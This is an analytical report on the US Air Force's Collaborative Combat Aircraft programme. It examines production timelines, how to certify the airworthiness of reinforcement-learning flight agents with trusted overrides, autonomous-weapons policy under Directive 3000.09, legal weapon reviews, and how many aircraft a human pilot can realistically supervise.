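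Eglin's test wing runs Emerald Flag, an exercise that concentrates on networks and command links. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that CCAs would play a small part, joining crewed fighters in an attack on enemy air power for the first time. Bartlett wanted to answer questions such as "does the radio work properly?" and whether the button for designating a target works. These questions are sensible for a first exercise, but they show that the aircraft are still far from a test of their tactics against a determined enemy. The exercise had only just begun in early December, so there are no results yet.

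### Production decisions and the aim of 500 aircraft

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. Officials said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that the aircraft met "rigorous mission requirements" and were ready for full-scale manufacturing. The YFQ-42A had first flown only ten months earlier and, after the crash, had been flying again for less than a month. Missile launches, control from an F-22 and the first large exercise came after the contracts.

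By June, engineers had flown the airframes, loaded them with inert weapons and run mission software on them. These tests provided enough evidence to support a decision about the airframes, but much less about the software. The Air Force acknowledged this difference by awarding the software work separately. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are competing for that work through two six-month phases, and the Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

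Buying the aircraft first limits the software, however, because an agent can use only the sensors and computing power that the aircraft carries. If the competition shows that reliable tactics need a better radar or a faster computer, a software update will not provide it.

Under the contracts, a supplier receives its full licence fee only if its software provides a combat capability that meets operators' needs, as judged partly by their feedback. This gives companies a reason to fix the problems pilots report. But pilots can report only the faults they encounter, so an agent that fails in one engagement in 2,000 could receive excellent feedback for years.

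The Air Force expects to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade. Rogoway reports that the next goal is at least 500 by 2032, and the Air Force eventually intends to have about 1,000. Growing from 150 at the end of 2029 to 500 at the end of 2032 would require about 117 deliveries a year. Anduril's new factory in Ohio can build up to 150 a year, so manufacturing may not limit the plan.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told reporters that the aircraft had met the goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A. An F-35A costs about $83 million, so each aircraft would cost roughly $28 million, and 500 would cost about $14 billion. That is cheap for a fighter but too expensive to lose carelessly, and a mistake affecting the whole fleet would be very costly.

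### The Air Force's case for fielding early

The Air Force mainly argues that waiting is also dangerous. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who helps manage these aircraft for Air Combat Command, told Aerospace America that rivals are building more aircraft and weapons, and that a traditional programme takes 15 to 20 years from design to first service. The CCA programme is going from design to initial production in under three years. Borger described the first aircraft as one step in a series, with open standards that let later versions work with the earlier ones.

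After the April crash, Helfrich defended the approach in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, saying that the programme accepts "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" and is set up to learn even by "failing forward". This is reasonable for an uncrewed prototype, since the crash destroyed one aircraft but hurt nobody and exposed a fault that could have destroyed others. It also helped that the programme had a second type, the YFQ-44A, which kept flying while the YFQ-42A was grounded.

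Delivering the aircraft to squadrons early would produce evidence much faster than testing alone. If 150 aircraft each flew twice a week, they would make 3,000 flights in ten weeks. The X-62A dogfight programme, at its pace, would need about 120 years to make as many. Squadrons would also fly in bad weather, with worn parts and tired crews, conditions that test programmes tend to avoid.

The first aircraft will follow instructions from a human operator, who will also decide whether to fire. The Air Force can start them on simple work, such as carrying extra missiles for a crewed fighter, and expand their role as it gains confidence in them. Aircraft that only carry missiles could be valuable long before anyone trusts them to plan their own attacks.

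### Objections from testers and auditors

Helfrich's argument depends on finding faults during testing. If the Air Force buys aircraft before the main tests, some faults may first appear in the squadrons instead of on the test range. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, made this objection to the F-35 programme for years. The Pentagon bought hundreds of the jets while it was still developing and testing them, then had to pay to modify those it had already received.

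GAO objects to the overlap, not to speed. For weapons programmes, it favours short development cycles in which users try a basic version and their experience shapes the next one. The CCA programme fits part of that advice well, because separate software makes many corrections easy and the Experimental Operations Unit lets airmen influence development early. The F-35 comparison is more worrying for parts that an update can't change and for faults found only after hundreds of aircraft have them.

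A fleet of identical agents differs from a group of pilots because a single fault can affect every agent. Suppose 100 aircraft fly a mission, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost. Now suppose instead that the mission has a 1% chance of triggering a fault in the software they all run, causing the loss of every aircraft.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost | 1 | 1 |
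| Chance of losing none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than five | About 0.05% | 1% |

The average loss is the same, but the shared fault rarely appears, and when it does, it destroys the whole force. Routine flying would seldom reveal it, but an enemy who discovered it could trigger it on purpose. Ten weeks of squadron flights therefore test engines, radios and autopilots well but provide only weak evidence about tactics that an opponent is trying to defeat.

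The Air Force is also relaxing its process for approving weapons on its aircraft. Colonel Alec Spencer, who directs the office responsible, wants to rely more on modelling and comparison with earlier aircraft. When the need is urgent, he will accept an "80% solution" instead of a 99.9% one. The percentage describes how complete the analysis is, not the chance that the weapon releases safely, and engineers must still spell out the remaining risk. But comparison with earlier aircraft works best when the new one flies in similar ways, and a learned agent may fire from a position that no pilot would choose. One agent flying the X-62A surprised its crew by pushing the aircraft into a dive.

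McMullen said that to trust an agent, people will need to question it after a mission and learn why it made a decision, as instructors do with pilots. Panellists at the same event acknowledged that "black-box" models make this difficult and that an enemy might fake communications. Trevithick and Altman also cite an Air Force general's warning that pilots controlling these aircraft risk being overwhelmed by data, and Marines' concern about keeping the drones from hitting the crewed aircraft they accompany. A human operator can protect against an agent's bad decisions only with enough time and attention to notice them.

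These objections apply most strongly to learned tactics, and the shared architecture offers a way to deliver aircraft before relying on them. Squadrons could fly with simple, mostly hand-written mission software while a learned agent runs in the background, receiving the same sensor data but unable to control the aircraft. Developers could then compare the agent's choices with those of the pilots and the simpler software over thousands of ordinary flights. Because the aircraft would never carry out the agent's choices, the comparison could not show how an opponent would have responded to them. The Air Force would still need live trials against pilots who are trying to win.

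## Airworthiness approval for software that was trained and not specified

Before a squadron can let a learned agent fly an aircraft, an airworthiness authority has to approve the aircraft and its software together. For ordinary software, the evidence traces each written requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests of that code. With a neural network, this tracing fails just below the top-level requirement. In April 2024, Colonel James Valpiani said that no certification pathway existed for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. As of December 2026, several pathways exist in draft, but no finished standard covers reinforcement learning. The most practical military option is to base the approval on a trusted override rather than on the agent.

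### How authorities approve ordinary flight software

The Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C) gives criteria for judging all crewed and uncrewed military aircraft, with standards and methods for showing compliance. The handbook is only guidance, so each US Air Force programme builds its own agreed list of criteria from it.

1. The programme selects and adapts the criteria that suit its aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Certification Basis* describes the resulting list as the measure against which engineers assess the design.
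2. Engineers gather evidence for each criterion and record it in a compliance report.
3. If the aircraft fails a criterion, they assess the risk, and a designated official decides whether to accept it.
4. The authority then authorises flight within stated limits.

Section 15 of the handbook covers software. Much of the detailed practice comes from DO-178C, the civil standard for developing airborne software. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the standard as a means of compliance. Under DO-178C, developers must provide more evidence as the possible harm from a fault increases, from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (a catastrophe, such as losing an aircraft and everyone on board).

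### The 500-foot requirement in hand-written code

Suppose the requirement is that the aircraft shall stay at least 500 feet from every other aircraft. Programmers can't code this directly, so engineers break it into smaller requirements. Let r be the other aircraft's position relative to the agent's aircraft, and v its relative velocity. If neither aircraft manoeuvres, they will be closest after a time t, at a distance m:

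$$t = -\frac{r \cdot v}{v \cdot v}, \qquad m = \lVert r + t\,v \rVert$$

A lower-level requirement might then be to command a turn away if t is positive and m is below 700 feet. The extra 200 feet allows for measurement error and the time the turn takes. One line of code implements this requirement, and the engineers record the link between the two.

At level A, tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough, and in each the other aircraft moves backwards at 1,000 feet per second relative to the agent's.

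| Other aircraft's position | t | m | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 ft ahead, 300 ft to the side | 6 s | 300 ft | Turn |
| 6,000 ft ahead, 2,000 ft to the side | 6 s | 2,000 ft | No turn |
| 2,000 ft behind, 300 ft to the side | −2 s | 300 ft | No turn |

Engineers also test values on either side of the limit, such as 699 and 701 feet, and unusual inputs. For example, two aircraft in perfect formation have no relative velocity, so the formula divides by zero. A reviewer who notices this adds a requirement for formation flight, and the programmer adds code to meet it. Engineers also trace each line of code back to a requirement. If a line serves no requirement, they have to explain or remove it, because it could make the aircraft do something nobody asked for.

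### The same requirement in a neural network

Suppose developers instead train a policy and deduct reward whenever it comes within 500 feet of another aircraft. The top-level requirement is unchanged, and testers can still measure the distance in flight. But the network's internal calculations have no lower-level requirements to meet.

A small policy with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and four control outputs has 74,756 adjustable numbers. None of them represents 500 feet, so if the aircraft passes at 400 feet, engineers can't find the number responsible and correct it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing a standard for such software, describes this low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

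Code coverage also becomes a poor measure of how thoroughly the software has been tested. The program that runs the network mainly multiplies and adds in a few loops, so a single test can execute every line and reach 100% coverage while examining only one of an enormous number of situations.

Tests near a limit also reveal less about a network. If the hand-written code turns the aircraft at 300 feet and at 699, an engineer can read the relevant line and confirm that it also turns the aircraft at 450. A network could pass both tests and still fail to turn at 450.

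Adding a requirement to the reward does not establish that the trained policy meets it, because standard reinforcement learning does not inherently account for the safety of intermediate decisions (*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, 2025). Some methods add safety constraints to training, but they also produce a set of weights, and the airworthiness authority still needs evidence that the finished policy meets the constraints.

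The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) reached a similar conclusion just over a month before agents first flew the X-62A. It notes that learned software typically fails some of the verification expectations in Section 15, so programmes may need special system architectures and their own adapted criteria. It advises them to consult the airworthiness experts early.

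### What has changed since Valpiani's remark

Breaking Defense reports that Valpiani made his remark while describing the X-62A dogfights, and adds that a machine's reasoning can be opaque. Agents had already flown the X-62A by then, but permission to test one aircraft with a safety pilot is much narrower than approval for squadron service. His remark fairly described the standard routes, but the Air Force's 2022 advisory had allowed a programme to negotiate its own, without specifying what evidence would be enough.

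The main effort to create a standard route to approval is ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee for it in 2019. The draft treats a trained model and the software that prepares its data as a single unit. Developers set requirements for the unit's data and performance, then fit the unit into the existing approval process for the whole aircraft.

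The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Reviewers can check whether those examples are accurate and cover the intended conditions. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to check, because the agent's own actions help determine which situations it meets. A reviewer would have to examine the simulator, the reward and the training opponents instead.

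The draft also stops at level C, which covers faults with major but not hazardous effects. A collision with a crewed fighter would be a level A event. Existing civil practice partly solves this by allowing developers to build one part to level A and another to level C if the two are independent and both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. An agent could be the level C part, with a conventional override at level A. But the first issue would still exclude the agent if it was trained by reinforcement learning.

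SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of their standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target date for an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The US Air Force plans to choose its main supplier of CCA mission software at about the same time.

EASA is working on non-binding guidance and formal rules. The latest draft of the guidance, a concept paper, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which people may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The proposed rules are narrower. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and that reinforcement learning will follow later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had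 not yet responded to public comments, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force advisory AA-22-02 | Issued October 2022, advisory | Includes learned software generally, but sets no detailed criteria | Mentions adaptive algorithms, but sets no detailed criteria |
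| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft, with publication due by 31 December | No | No |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024, guidance only | No | No |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, with comments closed in August | Yes | Not among the announced additions |
| EASA proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, with comments closed in March | No | Not in the announced scope |

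EASA does not approve military aircraft, but military authorities often borrow from civil standards. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of Proposed Issue 03, describes an approach they might borrow. Developers can't trace a network's output to a rule, so they define the conditions in which it should work and show that it stays within them. This approach suits an airliner better than a fighter, because an enemy has good reason to create conditions outside those the developers defined.

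### Formal verification of small networks

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a region, whereas a test checks one input at a time. Take a toy network with a single hidden unit, where m is the predicted miss distance in hundreds of feet:

$$h = \max(0,\; 7 - m), \qquad \text{output} = 10h - 5$$

The aircraft turns away if the output is positive. To prove that it turns for every predicted distance from 0 to 500 feet, let m range from 0 to 5. Then 7 − m lies between 2 and 7, and so does h. The output therefore lies between 15 and 65, which is always positive. The proof covers every value in the range, including 450 feet, without any testing.

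Larger networks are harder to verify because many hidden units can be zero for some inputs in the region and positive for others. In the worst case, a complete proof has to consider both possibilities for each such unit, which gives about a million combinations for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100.

A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. However, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the computation Reluplex requires grows exponentially with network size. They also cite a comparison of verification tools that found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

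Christensen and colleagues study a different approach for this family of collision-avoidance systems, whose designers start with a table of the best advice for each situation. Even a reduced horizontal table takes more than 2 gigabytes, and a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. The team's "safety net" shrinks the table in three steps.

1. Train a network to reproduce the table.
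2. Compare the two at every point in the table, and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong.
3. In flight, look for a stored correction first, and use the network only if there is none.

The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the stored corrections fixed the rest. For the simplified horizontal system, this reduced the size by almost a factor of 1,000. The guarantee covers the points in the table but not the situations between them. The full specifications also have up to 10,000 times as many situations as the simplified systems tested.

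Developers have no table of correct actions to check a dogfight agent against. They use reinforcement learning partly because nobody knows the best action in every position. Even if such a table existed, testers could not check every entry. An agent with only 20 inputs, each limited to ten values, would have 10²⁰ possible input combinations, and checking a billion of them per second would take more than 3,000 years.

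Developers could still prove narrower properties, for example that the agent never commands a turn towards a nearby friendly aircraft. But a correct command does not guarantee 500 feet of separation, which also depends on how the aircraft responds and what the other pilot does next. In the near term, formal methods will probably be more useful for the override, which is smaller and has a clear specification.

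### Approval that rests on a trusted override

*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to MIL-HDBK-516C. It presents an assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to its evidence, for a neural-network controller with a run-time assurance filter. The Air Force's advisory allows for this kind of special architecture.

In the 500-foot example, the hand-written check on t and m could serve as the override. The check has a complete chain from requirement to test, so the authority doesn't need the same chain for the agent. The authority does need evidence that the agent cannot bypass or delay the check, that the avoiding turn works whenever the check triggers it, and that a single sensor fault cannot cause errors in both the agent and the check.

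The guarantee also depends on the assumptions in the requirements, including the assumption in the formula for m that neither aircraft manoeuvres. Suppose an opponent is three seconds from its closest point, with a predicted miss distance of 1,000 feet, and turns towards the agent's aircraft at 5 g. In three seconds the turn moves it about 725 feet sideways, leaving only 275 feet between them. The check would not have detected any danger at the start, and by the time m fell below 700 feet there might not be room to escape.

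Engineers could assume the worst turn the opponent can make, but the override would then interrupt many ordinary dogfights. A more realistic requirement might guarantee 500 feet of separation from friendly aircraft, which share their positions and follow agreed rules, and accept a higher risk of colliding with an enemy aircraft. The authority would then be approving a weaker guarantee that engineers could support with evidence.

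### Re-approval after retraining

Traceability matters most when software changes. If a programmer raises the 700-foot threshold to 900, the recorded links show which tests depend on that line of code, and engineers repeat only those tests. But retraining can change all 74,756 numbers in the example network, and no record shows which old tests are safe to skip.

Suppose an approved agent starts losing to an enemy that releases a decoy and then attacks from below. Its developers add the tactic to their simulator and retrain the agent for three days. Some of the evidence that supported the original approval still applies to the retrained agent, and some does not.

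| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the aircraft | Still apply, but engineers must check whether the new tactic calls for more |
| Proof and tests of the override | Still hold if the override, sensors and aircraft are unchanged and the new tactic fits their assumptions |
| Tests of the code that runs the network | Still hold if the network's design and the computer are unchanged |
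| Formal proofs about the network | Must be repeated, because they apply only to the old weights |
| Simulated fights | Must be repeated against the old opponents as well as the new one |
| Evidence that the simulator is accurate | Holds only for manoeuvres and sensor conditions that engineers have already checked |
| Live flights of the agent | Count for the old version, so the new version starts from zero |

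The fights against old opponents test whether the agent can still handle them, and a fast simulator can run thousands in a day. Live flying is much slower. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 clean engagements, even on the generous assumption that they are all independent. At 17 engagements per flight, that is 18 flights, or more than eight months at the pace of the X-62A dogfight programme. Six VENOM F-16s flying twice a week each could finish in under two weeks, but the enemy could change tactics again in that time.

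In its guidebook for testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the factors that make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests, and advises involving testers early. Early involvement would help developers prepare the simulated tests before an update is urgent.

An air force could update learned agents faster by separating safety from tactics. It would keep the flight autonomy and the override fixed, and treat the policy as a replaceable part that must pass an agreed set of tests. The US Air Force already has a procedure for judging whether a modification affects airworthiness. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* lists it among current documents. If the override covered every hazard to the aircraft and to others, a retrained policy might need only a short airworthiness review.

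This arrangement would allow rapid updates without repeating the whole safety case, but the new policy might still perform worse in combat than the old one. The air force could limit that risk by installing the update on a few aircraft first and keeping the previous version ready to reload.

An agent that keeps learning in service is harder to approve because its weights can change after every flight or even during one. Any test result would soon apply to a policy that no longer exists, and 500 aircraft learning separately could end up with 500 different agents. Rowanhill and colleagues write that continued learning and complexity can make neural-network control systems difficult or impossible to certify under MIL-HDBK-516C. The practical alternative is to record data in flight, retrain on the ground, freeze the result and test it before loading it onto the fleet.

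### The military power to accept risk

A military authority can approve an aircraft that does not meet every airworthiness criterion. The Department of Defense requires an airworthiness assessment for all its aircraft, but lets each service adapt how it manages risk to military missions. The Air Force also has a non-standard assessment for when its technical authority decides that the service cannot reasonably complete the standard one.

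According to the U.S. Air Force, a technical authority first approves the estimate of how severe and how likely a mishap would be, and a separate risk acceptance authority then decides whether to accept the risk. This separation makes it harder for an official who urgently wants the aircraft to choose a convenient estimate.

The Air Force expresses the impact of a risk as its estimated cost over a future period. Suppose 150 CCAs each fly 200 hours a year, and their software causes one loss per 10,000 flight hours. The fleet would lose three aircraft a year, or about $84 million at $28 million each. An air force might accept these losses if the aircraft flew over the sea and spared pilots more dangerous missions.

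A civil regulator would be much stricter where people could die. If one in ten of those losses killed a pilot or someone on the ground, there would be one fatal loss per 100,000 flight hours. For airliners, civil regulators aim to keep each catastrophic failure condition below about one per billion flight hours, a rate 10,000 times lower.

A military service can accept the risk of using a learned agent before any civil standard covers it, but the official who accepts that risk still needs a credible estimate of it. Past flights cannot provide one when an enemy may have found a weakness in the agent. In a war, a commander might reasonably accept this uncertainty if the alternative were to send a pilot. The risk assessment should then give a range of possible losses, including the loss of every aircraft running the same policy, instead of a single loss rate.

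## US Directive 3000.09 and human judgment over the use of force

An armed CCA needs approval as a weapon as well as airworthiness approval. The main US policy for weapon approval is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows weapons that choose their own targets. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that this phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy.

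The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a US government paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. Human judgment here means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

### Testing and senior review

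Under Directive 3000.09, every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must pass developmental and operational tests that give "sufficient confidence" that it works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Read strictly, this requires testing against an opponent trained against the finished agent, as in the KataGo tests. But the directive does not specify how much time, computing power or access the adversary should have, so a few test pilots with a list of tactics might satisfy it.

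The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" these results. Paul Scharre, in notes published by CNAS (2023), calls the new wording, "sufficient confidence", softer. He is right, but no number of flights could ensure anything about a learned agent, whereas confidence can at least be quantified. The directive sets no numerical level and leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to be worked out in a process overseen by the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

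The directive's definition of failure is stricter than the one used in most published win rates. It includes losses of function caused by jamming, false signals and decoys, so developers must count failures caused by the enemy.

Some weapons also need to pass a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve its development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve its fielding. Before fielding, the officials check the test results, the operators' training, the controls for switching functions off, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".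 A law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. Before the 2023 update, an official confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that nobody had triggered the full process. After the update, DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons were under review. A CCA could therefore pass, skip or fail the review without the public knowing.

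### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so this section uses the 2023 version.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mainly aims to speed up adoption, but its definition of robustness is demanding. A robust system maintains a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". This definition suits air combat better than the civil drafts' reliance on defined conditions, although nobody has shown that a learned agent can meet it.

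Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline a week later. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked whether the Pentagon had analysed how a quick rewrite might increase the risk of friendly fire and civilian harm. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

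### A CCA with a pilot in charge, and one that loses its link

Whether a CCA needs the senior review depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft.

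The table applies these definitions to seven situations. The classifications are a reading of the text, not Pentagon rulings.

| Situation | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects one enemy flight, and the agent manoeuvres, ranks the targets and times the shots | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Pilot orders the CCA to attack any enemy fighter in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Link fails before the pilot selects a target, and the CCA flies home | Semi-autonomous | No |
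| Link fails after the pilot selects a flight, and the CCA continues the attack | Semi-autonomous while it can still recognise that flight | Probably not |
| Link fails, and the CCA may select new targets | Autonomous | Yes |
| CCA fires at attackers to protect a crewed fighter, and the pilot can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Possibly exempt |
| CCA fires at attackers to protect itself after its link fails | Autonomous, unsupervised | Yes |

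The first row matters most for learned agents. The directive lists ranking selected targets and "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. If a person had chosen the enemy flight, a trained policy could therefore make every tactical decision in a long-range fight without a senior review, though the testing rules would still apply.

Continuing an attack without a link is harder to classify. A missile that homes in on a target after launch also does this, and the directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous. But a missile flies for perhaps half a minute, while a CCA might pursue a group of enemy aircraft for ten minutes. In that time the aircraft can split up, mix with others or release decoys. If the agent then decides which of eight tracks belong to the original group, it is identifying targets, which the directive defines as target selection.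 A weapon that can't finish an engagement within its intended time and area must stop or ask its operator, so a CCA without a link would have to stop.

Software can enforce a time limit or a boundary fairly easily, as the X-62A's Guardrails flights showed for boundaries. It is much harder to guarantee that software will recognise the right aircraft after losing its track.

A CCA that can select its own targets in any intended mode needs the review, even if commanders expect to use that mode only when jamming cuts the link. The Air Force bought the airframes before choosing its main supplier of mission software, so a later software update could turn an exempt aircraft into one that needs approval.

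The self-defence exemptions cover weapons that defend crewed platforms against urgent or massed attacks, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Both require supervision by an operator who can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, which is impossible once the link has failed. Both also apply only to "materiel targets", a term for which the directive refers readers to a military dictionary. An enemy fighter is materiel, but it has a person inside. Human Rights Watch criticised the update for leaving key terms ambiguous.

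A pilot can also select a target with very little judgment. Under the directive, software may suggest targets to an operator without making the weapon autonomous, so a pilot who accepts a suggested target after a one-second look has still selected it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". Under such a rule, both a CCA and the source of its target track would come under scrutiny.

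### When retraining requires a new review

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Retraining an agent to handle a new decoy would change at least its algorithms and the expected countermeasures. Whether those changes are large enough to require a new review is a matter of judgement, and changes in the agent's behaviour would be a better measure than the number of altered network weights.

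Under the directive, engineers should be able to reprogram weapons rapidly, but they must then test that critical safety features still work. It organises these tests by "operating state", meaning what the system is doing, and each new or revised state needs its own tests. This works well for a hand-written hierarchy with separate branches for patrol, attack and return. But a trained policy may have a single "attack" state that covers thousands of manoeuvres, and retraining can change any of them without adding a state to the list.

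### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. One basic question is whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military target, because a weapon they can't direct this way is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

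More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Sweden, Germany, Britain, Australia, China and Russia. Sweden would therefore have to review a learned agent before adopting it as part of the Gripen's weapons. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews as a matter of US policy and explicitly includes modifications. Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are also outside the protocol. Article 36 does not prescribe a review method or require states to publish their findings, so joining the protocol doesn't guarantee a thorough review.

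Reviewers can look at a bomb's measured accuracy and blast size. They would need to know much more about a learned agent, because its accuracy depends on how it behaves.

- *Training.* Reviewers need to know which opponents, sensors and missile models the agent met, and what its reward paid for.
- *Target errors.* A single average would hide the cases that matter legally. Reviewers need the rate at which the agent attacks the wrong aircraft with decoys present, with tracks out of date, and with friendly or civilian aircraft nearby.
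- *Deliberate attack.* They need the results of an opponent trained to make this particular version fail, including one trained to make it fire at the wrong target.
- *Lost inputs.* They need to know what the agent does when a sensor or link fails halfway through an engagement.
- *Version.* All of this evidence has to come from the frozen policy and the computer that will fly, or the developers must show why older results still apply.

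No developer has published this set of evidence for an air combat agent, though governments may hold some of it. Reviewers need someone other than the developer to produce or check the evidence, but they don't need it to be public.

### Who checks the tests

The Air Force has its own operational test centre, but it also wants to acquire the aircraft. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office that reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, provides a more independent check. Under the directive, the office oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. It also approves operational test plans for major programmes.

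In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said the office had redundant and non-essential functions and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office's duties under the directive stayed the same, so about half as many people now have to carry them out.

The cuts came at a bad time for learned agents. The CCA programme alone has 12 possible combinations of software supplier and aircraft, each of which can change with every retraining, and a tester needs specialist knowledge to see what a simulator leaves out. The services and contractors can still run good tests with fewer people overseeing them. But the effect of the cuts will be hard to measure, because there will be no record of tests that were skipped when nobody insisted on them.

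### Whether a supervisor can catch an error

Human judgment also depends on what a supervisor notices. DARPA studied this in its Air Combat Evolution programme with an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat followed an algorithm's control commands, which made it seem to the pilot in the back that the aircraft was flying itself. The rear pilot worked on a separate battle-management task while sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses and gaze. Researchers compared the time the pilot spent on the task with the time spent checking on the aircraft.

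Whether a pilot keeps watching a machine is a sensible measure of trust, since people say they trust a machine more readily than they look away from it. It does not measure whether the trust is deserved. A pilot who stops checking can direct more aircraft but is less likely to notice when one makes a mistake.

A simple model shows how quickly attention runs out. Suppose a pilot looks at each of n displays in turn, for g seconds each. An error becomes visible w seconds before it is too late to correct, and the pilot needs r seconds to react. If w is at least r, the chance of catching the error is

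$$P = \min\left(1,\; \frac{g + w - r}{n\,g}\right)$$

If each glance lasts three seconds, the pilot takes two seconds to react and an error is visible for five seconds, a pilot watching their own aircraft and one CCA catches every error. The chance of catching an error falls to 67% with two CCAs and 40% with four. These numbers are invented, and the model is optimistic because it assumes that the pilot recognises an error on sight and that nobody is shooting at them. With only 1.1 seconds to impact, as in the X-62A dogfights, the pilot would have no chance of reacting in time, however few aircraft they watched.

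Research on ground operators supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) modelled how long drones wait for a person to notice them and work out what is happening. Including these delays reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, and by 36% even when operators stepped in only for exceptions. The XQ-58 tests at Eglin addressed a similar question in flight.

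Software that can recognise a mistake well enough to alert a busy pilot can often correct it too, so automatic protection is better than an alarm for collisions and altitude limits. HAVE HOLIDAYS, a programme flown alongside the X-62A's 2026 intercept tests, tested safety rules for autonomous aircraft. Such rules leave the supervisor with fewer errors to catch. People are more useful for slower questions, such as whether a radar contact is an enemy.

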